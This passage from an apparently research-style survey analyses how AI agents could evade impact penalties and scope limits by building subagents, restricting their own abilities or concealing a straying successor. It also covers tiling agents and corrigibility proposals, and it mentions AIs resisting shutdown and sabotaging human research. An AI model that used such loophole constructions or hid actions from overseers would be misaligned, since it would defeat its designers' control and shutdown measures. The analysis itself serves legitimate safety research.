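If the penalty applies only to gaining power, the agent must stay at least 8 turns from the red button. Its only penalty-free route to the blue button is a winding corridor that takes 28 turns, which reduces the reward's value to 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05. A subagent can go straight there in 9 turns, for a value of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. The agent therefore gains from building a subagent if doing so takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

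The subagent can use the short route because the formula measures only the agent's ability. When the subagent is one step from the red button, it could press the button on the next turn, so the subagent's ability is 0.9. The agent is still 8 turns away, so its ability is 0.430. This holds only if the agent has given up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent could get the button pressed in one turn, so the agent's ability would also be 0.9 and it would be penalized for the increase. The agent therefore programs the subagent early and makes the program hard to change.

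To add the subagent's ability to the formula, designers would have to define what the subagent "could" do. Armstrong compares the subagent with a boulder rolling past the button. Physics determines the boulder's path and a program determines the subagent's, and he sees no clear reason to say that the subagent could have turned south but the boulder could not.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an interlock that shuts an agent down when the combined power of the agent and its subagents passes a set level. If the agent's plans would take the combined power past that level, the interlock stops the agent before it finishes building the first subagent. If the combined power passes the level only after the subagent has started, the interlock stops the agent but not the subagent, which is unlikely to have an interlock of its own.

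The whole-episode baseline still partly constrains Armstrong's subagent. Suppose the only short route to the blue button crosses the red one. As the subagent approaches the red button, the agent can best get that button pressed by waiting. The agent's ability to get it pressed therefore rises from 0.9⁷ = 0.478 to 1, and the agent is penalized for the whole increase. To avoid this penalty, the subagent has to take a longer route.

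This restriction is weaker than the original one because the designers wanted the agent never to gain the ability to press the red button, while the subagent only has to avoid pressing it. In a variation where the button counts as pressed only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns, the subagent can walk across it by pausing for one extra turn. The agent would be penalized for doing the same, because the formula measures what it could achieve if it tried, and if it were trying to press the button, it would not take the extra turn.

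Losing power works differently. Armstrong moves the red button so that the agent starts 15 turns away, with an ability of 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206, and he supplies a subagent without legs. If the agent gives up its legs, it can no longer walk to the button. Unless the subagent presses the button within 15 turns, the agent's ability falls below the baseline and it incurs a penalty. If the subagent presses it, the button is used up, the agent's ability falls to zero, and the penalty continues from then on.

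The agent can avoid both outcomes by building a subagent that obeys it. It could then order the subagent onto the red button at any time, so it keeps its ability without ever giving the order. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) similarly predicts that penalties that preserve flexibility will favour subagents that the agent can easily stop or redirect, at least when resources are limited and the future is uncertain. It adds that mathematical proofs about the safety of subagents are still largely missing.

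The difference arises because an agent and a subagent working together can do at least as much as the agent can by directing its own actions alone. If the agent has enough power, then so does the pair, so a penalty for losing power covers both. But the pair may have far too much power while the agent has very little. The only protection against gains is that the pair can't actually achieve more for the auxiliary goal than the agent could by trying. For example, if the red button gets pressed, the agent's ability to get it pressed must have risen first.

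A penalty on both kinds of change, as in AUP, combines the two results:

| What the agent pays for | Does a subagent escape the penalty? | What still binds the subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining power | Mostly | It must not press the red button |
| Losing power | No | The agent must still be able to get the button pressed |
| Both | Gains mostly escape, losses do not | It must leave the button alone but remain ready to press it on the agent's order, no sooner than the agent could have done originally |

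Armstrong compares the last case with carrying a bank card and very little cash. He then describes what he calls the ultimate subagent, which shuts the agent in a box and promises to obey certain orders that the agent will never give. The agent's measured abilities hardly change, while the subagent gathers power.

He admits that all this requires satisfying many constraints at once, especially with a large set of auxiliary goals. But he worked out suitable programs by hand, and a capable agent would have a much wider choice of actions. The subagent can also leave some penalty in place, as long as it is lower than the agent would incur by doing the same work itself.

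### Measures that do not mention the agent

Krakovna's own measure is relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. A state that the agent can get to in N steps has a reachability of γ^N, and one that it can never get to has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss over all states:

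d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

If the greenhouse agent smashes a pane, 10 of 100 states, each previously 4 steps away, become permanently unreachable. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 10 × 0.9⁴/100 ≈ 0.066.

Reachability and AUP are both indexical, meaning they depend on what one particular agent can do. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a measure usually called "twenty billion questions", after its huge list of facts about the world, such as air pressure in Dhaka and share prices in Shanghai. This measure is not indexical, because its formula does not refer to who changed those facts.

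For each measure, Armstrong asked whether the agent can build a subagent without a penalty and whether it has any incentive to do so. The agent has an incentive when the subagent neutralises the penalty, so the incentive depends on the baseline.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Neutralised under the one-step baseline? | Neutralised under the whole-episode baseline? |
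|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUP | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Twenty billion questions doesn't penalise the agent for building a subagent inside its box, because this doesn't yet change any of the listed facts. Relative reachability doesn't either, if its list of states leaves out details of the agent and its subagents. Building a subagent is harder under AUP because it usually increases the agent's power, but the agent only needs to find one way of building it that doesn't.

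At first Armstrong thought that the "twenty billion questions" measure gave the agent no reason to delegate. Krakovna pointed out that the baseline matters as well as the measure, and Armstrong then showed that the one-step version of any measure fails. If the agent waits forever, the actual world and the baseline world are identical at every step, so any formula that compares them returns zero.

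Under the whole-episode baseline, a separate subagent is no better than an extra arm for avoiding the questions, because the air pressure in Dhaka changes by the same amount either way. Relative reachability also holds, since it penalises only losses. Armstrong concludes that subagents do more damage to AUP than to relative reachability. A subagent gets around AUP's restriction on gaining power, which was the measure's purpose, but relative reachability still keeps options open as intended.

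A subagent in effect turns AUP into the "twenty billion questions" measure, replacing a rule against being able to change certain things with a rule against changing them. It may be a poor version of that measure. Armstrong and Levinstein intended their questions to detect any expansion by the agent, but ordinary auxiliary goals may not detect it, so a subagent could become very powerful before it affected any of them.

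### Escaping by self-restraint

Armstrong's diagnosis is that AUP calculates its penalty from what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own abilities, even without a subagent. Suppose the agent in the first grid can disable its ability to turn while walking. It can then walk past the red button to the blue one without ever being able to press the red one on the way. A subagent gives the agent much finer control over such restrictions.

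A penalty that rewards this is time-inconsistent, because the agent at one moment wants to restrict what it can do later. Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that starts 7 squares from a red button and has two routes to a blue one. The short route takes 8 turns and passes within 3 squares of the red button. The long route takes 46 turns and goes as far as 30 squares away. Under the one-step baseline, the robot is penalized for every change in its distance from the red button. Its third option is to block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for the next n turns.

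With γ = 0.9, a blue button worth 2, a red button worth 1 and n = 40, the totals are as follows:

| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Long route | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block southward moves, then take the short route | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The robot incurs one large penalty when it blocks itself, because reaching the red button would then take 43 turns instead of 7. After that, it can walk past the button without further penalty. Blocking itself is an advantage only at some values of γ. At γ = 0.95, the one large penalty would be 0.59, compared with 0.32 for simply walking, so the robot would not block itself.

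The half-weight greenhouse agent rewrote itself to prevent a decision that it would otherwise have made. This robot, however, has no reason to go south, so preventing that move changes only the imaginary journey to the red button that the formula uses to measure the robot's ability.

The whole-episode and starting-state baselines can create the same incentive. Armstrong traces it to the formula's search for the best action the agent could take, rather than to the baseline. The result of that search depends on which actions are available to the agent. Twenty billion questions has no such search, and its penalty depends only on the state of the world and the baseline state, so the agent has no reason to limit its later choices.

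This distinction partly depends on how designers describe the world. They could describe a blocked robot as still having the action "go south", but in a state where that action does nothing. The penalty then depends only on states, and the robot is time-consistent by the formal definition, but it still has the same reason to put itself in that state. A reader of Armstrong's post thought this kind of self-restriction is sometimes useful, because an agent may avoid a penalty by gaining power only for one narrow purpose.

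### Turner's reply

Turner agreed that an agent could make its measured power differ from its real power, and called this the main open problem for impact measures. He proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's main goal. He reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at that goal, so penalizing increases in its ability to achieve the goal should remove the incentive to seek power.

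This blocks the original trick. Armstrong's subagent keeps the agent's ability to press the red button constant by being ready to restrain the agent. The agent loses nothing by this because it doesn't want to press that button. If the penalty concerns the blue button instead, restraining the agent means getting less of what the agent wants.

Turner made several further changes. The agent can collect immediate reward without a penalty, since the aim is to stop it from gaining power and not from doing its job. It pays only for increases in its ability. The penalty also no longer shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful:

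penalty = λ × max(V_act − V_wait, 0) / (V − Q_wait)

V_act is the best future score on the main goal that the agent could expect after acting, and V_wait is the best it could expect after waiting one turn. The denominator is what the agent would lose overall by waiting that turn. In the off-switch test, the older version disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, and the new version did so only at λ up to 0.125.

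Armstrong replied with a new construction, based on a problem that another reader had found. Suppose the subagent takes 5 turns to build and then needs 9 turns to reach the blue button. The agent programs it to wait one turn if it is finished on time, and to start immediately if it is finished one turn late. If the agent keeps building, the subagent presses the button on turn 5 + 1 + 9 = 15. If the agent pauses for a turn, the subagent presses it on turn 6 + 9 = 15. V_act and V_wait are therefore equal throughout the construction, and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is running, the agent waits for ever and incurs no penalty. The one-turn delay lowers the reward from 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23 to 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21.

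Turner's change therefore removes one loophole but does not block the general construction. He accepted Armstrong's diagnosis and attributed the remaining problem to the exact way the formula measures inaction. He expected designers to find a fix, as they had for earlier problems with AUP, but acknowledged that this one might be harder because none of his other improvements had solved it.

The whole-episode baseline would catch the subagent, because the agent's best attainable score rises as any robot approaches the blue button. But the score would rise just as much if the agent walked there itself, so the penalty could no longer separate gaining power from finishing the task.

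### What this means for a scope limit

A scope limit can refer to an agent ("this agent must not become able to take the neighbours' water") or to an outcome ("the neighbours must not lose water"). The table shows how three penalties of weight 1 would affect the score of the greenhouse agent's unlimited helper, which raises the yield to 0.95 and causes the neighbours a loss of 0.30. The helper that keeps to the greenhouse scores 0.90 under all three.

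| What the agent pays for | Penalty for the unlimited helper | Score | Helper chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming better able to take the water itself | 0 | 0.95 | unlimited |
| Water lost, compared with waiting one step | 0 | 0.95 | unlimited |
| Water lost, compared with a season in which the agent never acted | 0.30 | 0.65 | limited |

The agent avoids the first penalty by making the helper independent. This leaves the neighbours worse off than if the agent had taken the water itself, because nobody can call the helper back. A rule that restricts only the agent's own actions has the same weakness. The second penalty covers the right outcome but compares it with the wrong baseline, which is what would happen if the agent waited one more step. The water disappears after the agent has switched the helper on and stopped acting, so waiting would make no difference.

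A limit survives delegation better if it requires the agent to keep an ability than if it forbids the agent from gaining one. If the agent must always be able to close every pump on the shared main, it can't release a helper that would ignore an order to stop pumping. But it could technically meet this requirement by releasing a helper that obeys only an order the agent will never give.

An outcome limit also needs a sensible baseline to keep the agent from interfering with people. If the greenhouse agent lost points whenever the neighbours' tank ran low, it would gain by stopping them from watering their own beans. One reader of Armstrong's post noticed a similar danger in AUP, where removing the comparison with inaction might close the subagent loophole but would also give the agent a reason to stop any human from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish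 humans from subagents. Comparing the tank with a season in which the agent never acted avoids most of this problem, since the neighbours would have watered their beans in that season too.

Even then, the limit covers only outcomes the designers measure. If they record the tank's level at the end of each week, the helper can drain it on Monday and refill it by Sunday, just as Armstrong's subagent pauses for an extra turn on the red button. The helper could also buy up the district's pumps without touching the tank.

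## Could the agent trust a successor to keep the limit, and would it care?

Everitt and colleagues found self-modification harmless only for an agent that anticipates what its modified version will do. That is difficult when the new version is more capable. If the greenhouse agent could predict everything a better planner would do, it would already plan that well itself. So it has to rely on general facts about how the successor decides, much as a weak chess player can expect a grandmaster to win without knowing the moves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this requirement the Vingean principle. They found that an agent that acts only on proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

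### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the greenhouse agent opens a valve only after proving that this is safe for the crop. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, T. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T but finds proofs faster. It reasons as follows:

1. The successor will open a valve only if it has a proof in T that this is safe.
2. So every valve the successor opens will have a proof of safety in T.
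3. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. So every valve the successor opens will be safe to open.

The agent acts only on proof, so it has to prove the third step in T, even though it already relies on T for all its own decisions. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits when it can do this. T can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only if T can also prove P.

To see why, let P be "flooding the greenhouse is safe", and suppose T can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. Now take a sentence L that reads "if L has a proof, then flooding is safe". Any system with enough arithmetic can express such a self-referential sentence. Assume L has a proof. Then T also proves that L has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this fact with L gives a proof that flooding is safe, so by our supposition flooding is safe. So if L has a proof, flooding is safe.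 This statement is L, so we have proved L. L therefore has a proof, so flooding is safe.

The argument doesn't depend on water or tomatoes, so it works for any statement. If T contained the third step for every statement, it would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. A consistent T therefore can't contain that step, and the agent can't approve the successor this way. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust by formal proof the Löbian obstacle.

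### Partial ways round it

One workaround is to build a successor that can prove less. T may be able to prove that a weaker system T₁ is reliable, so the agent can approve a successor that uses T₁. That successor can approve one that uses a still weaker T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with ten such layers gets ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor.

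Another approach is to restrict the environment. Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if the agents can prove some basic facts about their surroundings. Soares proved in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014) that one kind of causal graph, a map of which events affect which, meets the conditions.

In James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), the agent no longer has to prove that its successor's actions will be safe, only that safety proofs will exist when they are needed. This avoids the step from "there is a proof" to "it is safe", which Löb's theorem blocks. Payor describes the result as an agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions, though he expects the method to be brittle. One commenter objected that the agent would usually distrust variants that had solved the same self-referring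 definition differently, then withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes those variants provably equivalent. Those variants are very similar to the agent, however, and a successor with a new design might not be.

### Trust without proof

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues built on this. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other.

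Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain (100 − 10)/2 = $45. An ordinary agent refuses once it sees heads, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that would pay. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it has no such reason.

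In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that only outward behaviour affects the agent's utility, and for any plan that includes self-modification, there is a plan without it that produces the same behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything in advance and never has to trust anyone.

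A more realistic version chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to having pressed red the first time, its expected payoff in dollars is 5p for red and 10(1 − p) for green. It therefore presses red if p is above two-thirds, although always pressing green would have been better.

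Demski and colleagues show that this kind of agent also has no reason to rewrite itself if it avoids such coordination failures and several other conditions hold. Each rewrite may change only one response and may not trigger further rewrites. The agent must also know how valuable its best future action will be, or overestimate it, before knowing which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated online note, relaxes the last condition. If the agent's estimate is off by ε, a rewrite can gain it at most ε. The error must still shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible rewrites at once. Learning may not achieve that, because an agent never observes all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

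Real agents also lack the time to finish every calculation. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) mentions a limited tiling result for such agents, based on a framework called logical induction. A version for agents that are also updateless was still a conjecture in 2025.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, gives the agent goals about how its own goals may change, so that the changes shrink toward zero, rather than asking it to verify each successor. He relies mainly on a theorem about processes that bring any two starting points closer together. If every rewrite halves the distance between goal systems and the first one shifts the agent's goals by 0.1, later ones can add at most 0.05, 0.025 and so on, so the total shift is at most 0.2. Goertzel says that he only sketches the proofs. Under the theorem, every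 starting point also leads to the same end point, so a scope limit present at the start would last only if the end point included it.

None of these results is specifically about scope limits. Demski and colleagues doubt that a desirable property will usually tile (pass from each agent to its successor) on its own, because any other property used in the argument that it tiles has to persist too. A greenhouse agent that kept its limit but changed how it forecasts could lose the limit at the next rewrite.

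### Salib's argument that an AI would hold back

An agent that can't trust a successor might decline to build anything stronger than itself. Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs capable of improving themselves would do this. People worry about powerful AI because its goals might differ from theirs and because almost any goal gives it a use for resources and a reason to protect itself. Salib observes that an AI considering a more capable successor has the same reasons to worry about it.

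Copying the goal to a successor doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a paperclip-making AI gets credit only for the clips it makes itself. If it gives a stronger AI the same scoring rule, the stronger AI gets credit only for its own clips and competes with its maker for metal.

An agent and its successor could share a scoring rule, even the same running copy of its code. But training may have given the original agent a different goal that happened to go along with high scores, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Salib's example is an AI that earned its reward by bending metal and now values bending. Its successor, trained on the same reward, discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor does better by the scoring rule, but it is a disaster for the original's goal because it uses up metal that the original wants to bend.

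Misgeneralisation has happened in experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An AI that wanted to pass on its real goal would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters, and human researchers have not yet managed much the same task.

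How far an AI improves itself then depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: improving AI, recognising the risk, or aligning a stronger system with its own goals. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then improving AI, then alignment, because most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off around human ability, at least if the AIs could influence it. If alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it soon, which would also be good news.

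Salib considers whether competition would force AIs to improve anyway, as it seems to force companies. He thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. They might also hold back human research by adding bugs or corrupting data, so an AI that is cautious about successors is not necessarily safe.

### Copies, edits and gambles

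Salib discusses two kinds of improvement that carry less risk, running many exact copies of an AI and moving it to faster hardware. He cautions that large groups often behave in ways their members did not intend, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities. He also expects most learned goals to refer to the AI itself, which would make copies into rivals. This last point carries less weight for the greenhouse agent. A copy would help if the agent values the yield of one greenhouse, whoever produces it, and would compete for the same beds only if the agent values just the tomatoes it grows itself.

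Thornley uses Salib's argument to defend his own proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown. He argues that an agent can easily make an exact copy of itself by copying a long list of parameters, and that the copy will share its attitude to shutdown. To build a copy that lacked this attitude but kept its abilities, the agent would have to find the right parameters to change. That would probably take a training process, which would raise the alignment problem again. Thornley adds that people could watch for and train against this one activity much more easily than they could guard against every possible form of resistance. He concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents.

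His remark applies best to a limit that training has spread through an agent's parameters. It applies less well to a limit in a line of instructions or a command filter, because the agent can omit these when it copies itself. Omitting them takes no training and may look like ordinary copying from outside.

An agent may lose even a learned limit through a series of small changes. Salib's argument is strongest against a large change, such as training a new system from scratch. An agent could instead adjust a copy slightly, test it, and discard it if the yield fell. Suppose each adjustment has a 1% chance of causing an unwanted change in the copy's goals. After 20 adjustments, the chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Testing can reduce this chance, but only for changes that show up in the test.

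Building a successor can still be worth the risk. Suppose the greenhouse agent gets 0.80 by working alone. A stronger successor would bring 0.95 if it shared the agent's goal and 0.10 if it didn't. If p is the probability that it doesn't, the successor's expected value is 0.95 − 0.85p, so the agent builds it if p is below about 18%. An agent that expects its developers to replace it soon has less to lose and may accept worse odds. Salib makes a good case that a capable planner would see the danger in a stronger successor. How often it would refuse to build one depends on these payoffs and probabilities, and on how present-day models judge their replacements.

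### Where the caution stops

The obstacles to trust apply to whatever the agent is trying to protect. A proof-based greenhouse agent must prove that its successor will be safe for the crop, but it needs no proof about the neighbours. An agent that works with probabilities needs a good estimate of the yield. By Demski and colleagues' definition, that agent "trusts" its successor's conduct outside the greenhouse even if it knows nothing about what the successor does there, because it has no preference for changing that conduct.

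Two greenhouses show the difference. In both, the agent would get a tomato yield of 0.80 by working alone. The first greenhouse shares a water main with the district. A successor that keeps the limit would raise the yield to 0.90, but one without the limit would also water other people's fields, which would drain the main and cut the yield to 0.50. The second greenhouse has its own well. A successor without the limit would use the neighbours' land and machines, but this wouldn't affect the tomatoes.

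| Chance that the successor lacks the limit | Expected yield with a shared main | Expected yield with its own well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With the shared main, the agent refuses any successor that is more than 25% likely to lack the limit. If an inspection could reduce that risk from 50% to 5%, the successor would be worth 0.88, so the agent would give up as much as 0.08 of the yield for the inspection. Here Salib's reasoning protects the neighbours, although the agent cares only about its water supply.

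With the well, the agent builds the successor even if the successor is certain to lack the limit. It would not give up 0.001 of the yield to inspect the successor, or to train the limit back in if the upgrade had removed it. Its tests would not reveal the loss either. A successor that had learned to open every valve within reach would pass any trial where the only valves were the greenhouse's own, just as the key-collecting AI looked competent while keys were scarce.

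A narrow goal therefore weakens Salib's argument where the designers need it. Any strong rival threatens his paperclip maker, because both want all the metal there is, but the greenhouse agent is threatened only by a rival that might damage the greenhouse. A very powerful successor might do that, so the agent would want assurance that it wouldn't, but a successor that reliably spared the greenhouse and took everything else would satisfy the agent.

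Designers could try to turn the second case into the first by closing the greenhouse whenever they find a successor at work outside it. The agent would then lose its crop if its successor strayed and someone noticed. It could prevent this by making sure either that the successor has the limit or that nobody notices it straying. Thornley expects the agents in his own proposal not to give up anything for concealment, because they will not give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely. The greenhouse agent has no such restraint and would choose whichever response left more tomatoes.

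## Can the goal be written so that the limit covers whatever the agent builds?

An agent whose goal covers only its greenhouse will accept a successor that leaves the tomatoes there unharmed but takes everything else. Its designers could change the goal so that any loss to the neighbours also counts as a loss to the agent.

### Charging for harm, whoever causes it

With a penalty of weight λ = 1 on harm outside the greenhouse, the unlimited helper's score falls from 0.95 to 0.65, so the agent builds the limited helper, which scores 0.90.

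The penalty depends on the harm, regardless of who causes it, so it covers subagents without anyone having to decide what counts as one. It needs the whole-episode baseline, because a subagent can evade a penalty based on a comparison with one step of waiting.

The penalty also gives the agent a reason to inspect its successors. It had no such reason in the greenhouse with its own well, where a successor brought a yield of 0.90 with or without the limit. Now suppose that λ is 1 and that a successor without the limit would do 0.30 of harm to the neighbours. A successor that is 50% likely to lack the limit is worth 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, less than the 0.80 from working alone. If an inspection cut that risk to 5%, the successor would be worth 0.885, and the agent would give up as much as 0.085 of the yield for the inspection.

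All this requires λ to stay above 1/6, or about 0.17. Designers can't just choose a huge λ, because almost everything has some outside effect. Suppose the limited helper's fans disturb the neighbours a little, a harm of 0.02. Above λ = 5, the agent would work alone rather than build it. Suppose also that a third helper could yield 0.05 more than the limited one by doing 0.02 more harm. Only a λ above 2.5 would rule it out. The designers would then need a λ between 2.5 and 5, and would have to choose it before knowing what helpers the agent might think of.

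The agent must also foresee the harm, because it can only apply the penalty to its own forecast when it decides. It may not be able to forecast what a more capable helper will do. If it assigns only a 10% chance to the unlimited helper taking the water, it expects a harm of 0.03. At λ = 1 the helper is then worth 0.92, so the agent builds it.

Another problem with a penalty is that it makes the agent care about the outside world. Suppose run-off from the greenhouse has a 20% chance of spoiling some of the neighbours' beans, a harm of 0.10. At λ = 1 the expected penalty is 0.02. If the agent could build a helper to dig a drain across the neighbours' land for 0.01 of the yield, it would do so without asking them, unless the formula counted the digging as harm. A formula that penalises every change is worse. If a neighbour wants to give up growing beans because the greenhouse's tomatoes are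 so cheap, the agent gains by keeping her growing them, whereas an agent indifferent to the neighbours would have no reason to interfere.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to penalties on more general grounds. They consider an agent that loses utility for deceiving its programmers, blocking its off switch or building new agents without off switches. Such an agent still wants what the penalties are meant to prevent, so it has a reason to search for methods the penalties don't cover. They think running such a search is dangerous even if nobody expects it to succeed. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

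This objection is strongest against a penalty for building a certain kind of agent, because the greenhouse agent can get the water by building something else. A penalty on the neighbours' loss is harder to get around. But the water is still worth 0.05, so the agent will gain from any mistake in how the designers measured that loss.

### Requiring new agents to inherit the limit

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a corrigible agent, meaning one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. One is that the agent should have a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. A scope limit could similarly require the agent to build only helpers that keep to the greenhouse and apply the same requirement to anything they build.

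They then tried to write a utility function that would meet all five requirements. In their model, the agent acts, people press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes the normal task, and another, U_S, rewards a proper shutdown. If the designers simply switch from one to the other when somebody presses the button, the agent will try to cause the press if shutdown is worth more to it and prevent the press if shutdown is worth less. A technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference removes this incentive with a correction term f for the agent's first action a:

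- Button not pressed: U = U_N
- Button pressed: U = U_S + f(a)
- f(a) = E[U_N if not pressed] − E[U_S if pressed]

The correction makes the outcome equally valuable to the agent whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button, so the agent never gives anything up to change the chance of a press. It shuts down when the button is pressed, but it has no reason to make its helpers shut down too. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. In a greenhouse version, the agent could save a little time, worth 0.001 of the yield, by leaving out the command that stops the machines.

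| Software for the machines | U_N if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the stop command | 0.900 | 1 | −0.100 | 0.900 |
| Ignores the stop command | 0.901 | 0 | 0.901 | 0.901 |

Runaway machines are a complete failure under U_S, but the correction cancels the whole loss, so the agent leaves out the stop command. Soares and colleagues prove that it will do this however little this saves and however bad the failure is.

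The correction can also lead the agent to build something harmful. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent judges its plans by the unpressed case, so it values the plan with the arm at 10 instead of 5. Armstrong's original version of the technique avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

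Soares and colleagues trace the difficulty to a conflict between two of their requirements: the agent should pass on its shutdown behaviour, but should otherwise pursue its normal task as well as it can. An agent that won't sacrifice any task performance for the first requirement leaves the stop command out of the machines it builds. If it will sacrifice any amount, it might use most of its resources to check repeatedly that those machines would stop, much as Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips. Soares and colleagues did not find a principled way to decide how much performance the agent should sacrifice.

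Helpers can also break a scope limit together even if each one obeys it. Suppose the greenhouse agent may draw 50 litres a day from the shared main, and every helper inherits the same rule. Twenty helpers may then draw 1,000 litres a day. To prevent this, the agent and its helpers would have to share one allowance, so somebody would have to know how many helpers there are.

The limit also has to apply to the agent's internal parts, such as the forecasting routine that would use any number of computers. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Task (AI goal)* gives a similar case, a subprocess that tries to improve its use of memory as far as possible. A condition that applies only to new agents would miss these parts, because no new agent has been built.

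*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer to a utility maximiser to make it corrigible. The layer is designed to give the agent an incentive to protect key parts of it, which the indifferent agent lacked. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of non-hostile worlds and illustrates it in a simulator, but forces in a hostile world may be strong enough to break it.

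### Scoring each action as if the agent could refuse correction

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an arbitrary goal and constructs a corrigible version of it. The construction first gives the agent a free way to refuse any change to its goal, so that it has no need for expensive ways of preventing one. It then scores every action as if the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent accepts instead:

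new reward = Q(action, refusing changes) + δ if the agent accepts changes

Here Q is the action's long-run value under the original goal. The new goal is myopic, so the agent considers only this reward for its present action. It can still behave as if it planned ahead, because Q already includes the value of later consequences.

In Hudson's main example, an agent walking to a target must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can detour to a button that disables such requests. The values below are invented, with δ = 0.01.

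| What the agent does | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes directly and refuses shutdown | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Goes directly and accepts shutdown | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Presses the button first and refuses shutdown | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Presses the button first and accepts shutdown | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The agent now goes directly and accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that the construction gives a corrigible goal whenever the original goal places no value on the agent having that goal. Until someone requests a change, the new goal does as well as the old one, assuming that the same action leads to the same outcome whichever goal the agent has. Ties remain a weakness, as they were for the greenhouse agent. If the agent loses nothing by blocking a change, it has no reason not to, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel for changes leaves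 the agent at least slightly worse off by its own goal.

The construction also protects against deliberate self-modification. The agent gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that rewrites the agent's goal takes effect too late to raise the reward.

The basic version doesn't stop the agent from building a helper that resists correction, so Hudson adds two features. First, the agent can refuse changes to its helpers as well as to itself, so when it scores its plans, it values a helper that people can correct at least as highly as one they can't. Second, the agent incurs a penalty for any action that creates a helper that isn't "recursively corrigible". A recursively corrigible helper is corrigible itself and has no incentive to create agents that aren't. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst values the agent could otherwise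 get, so no gain can make up for it.

Hudson then proves that the agent's new goal is recursively corrigible and does not reduce performance when nobody requests a change. He measures performance by the goal with the penalty included, so if the greenhouse agent had to give up an incorrigible helper that would have raised the yield by 0.05, this would not count as lower performance.

The theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to others and suggests, for the near future, listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Such a list would cover a successor that the greenhouse agent trained from scratch, but not a copy of the agent running elsewhere under new instructions or a contractor it hired. The method therefore still needs the definition that Armstrong thought almost impossible to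 give.

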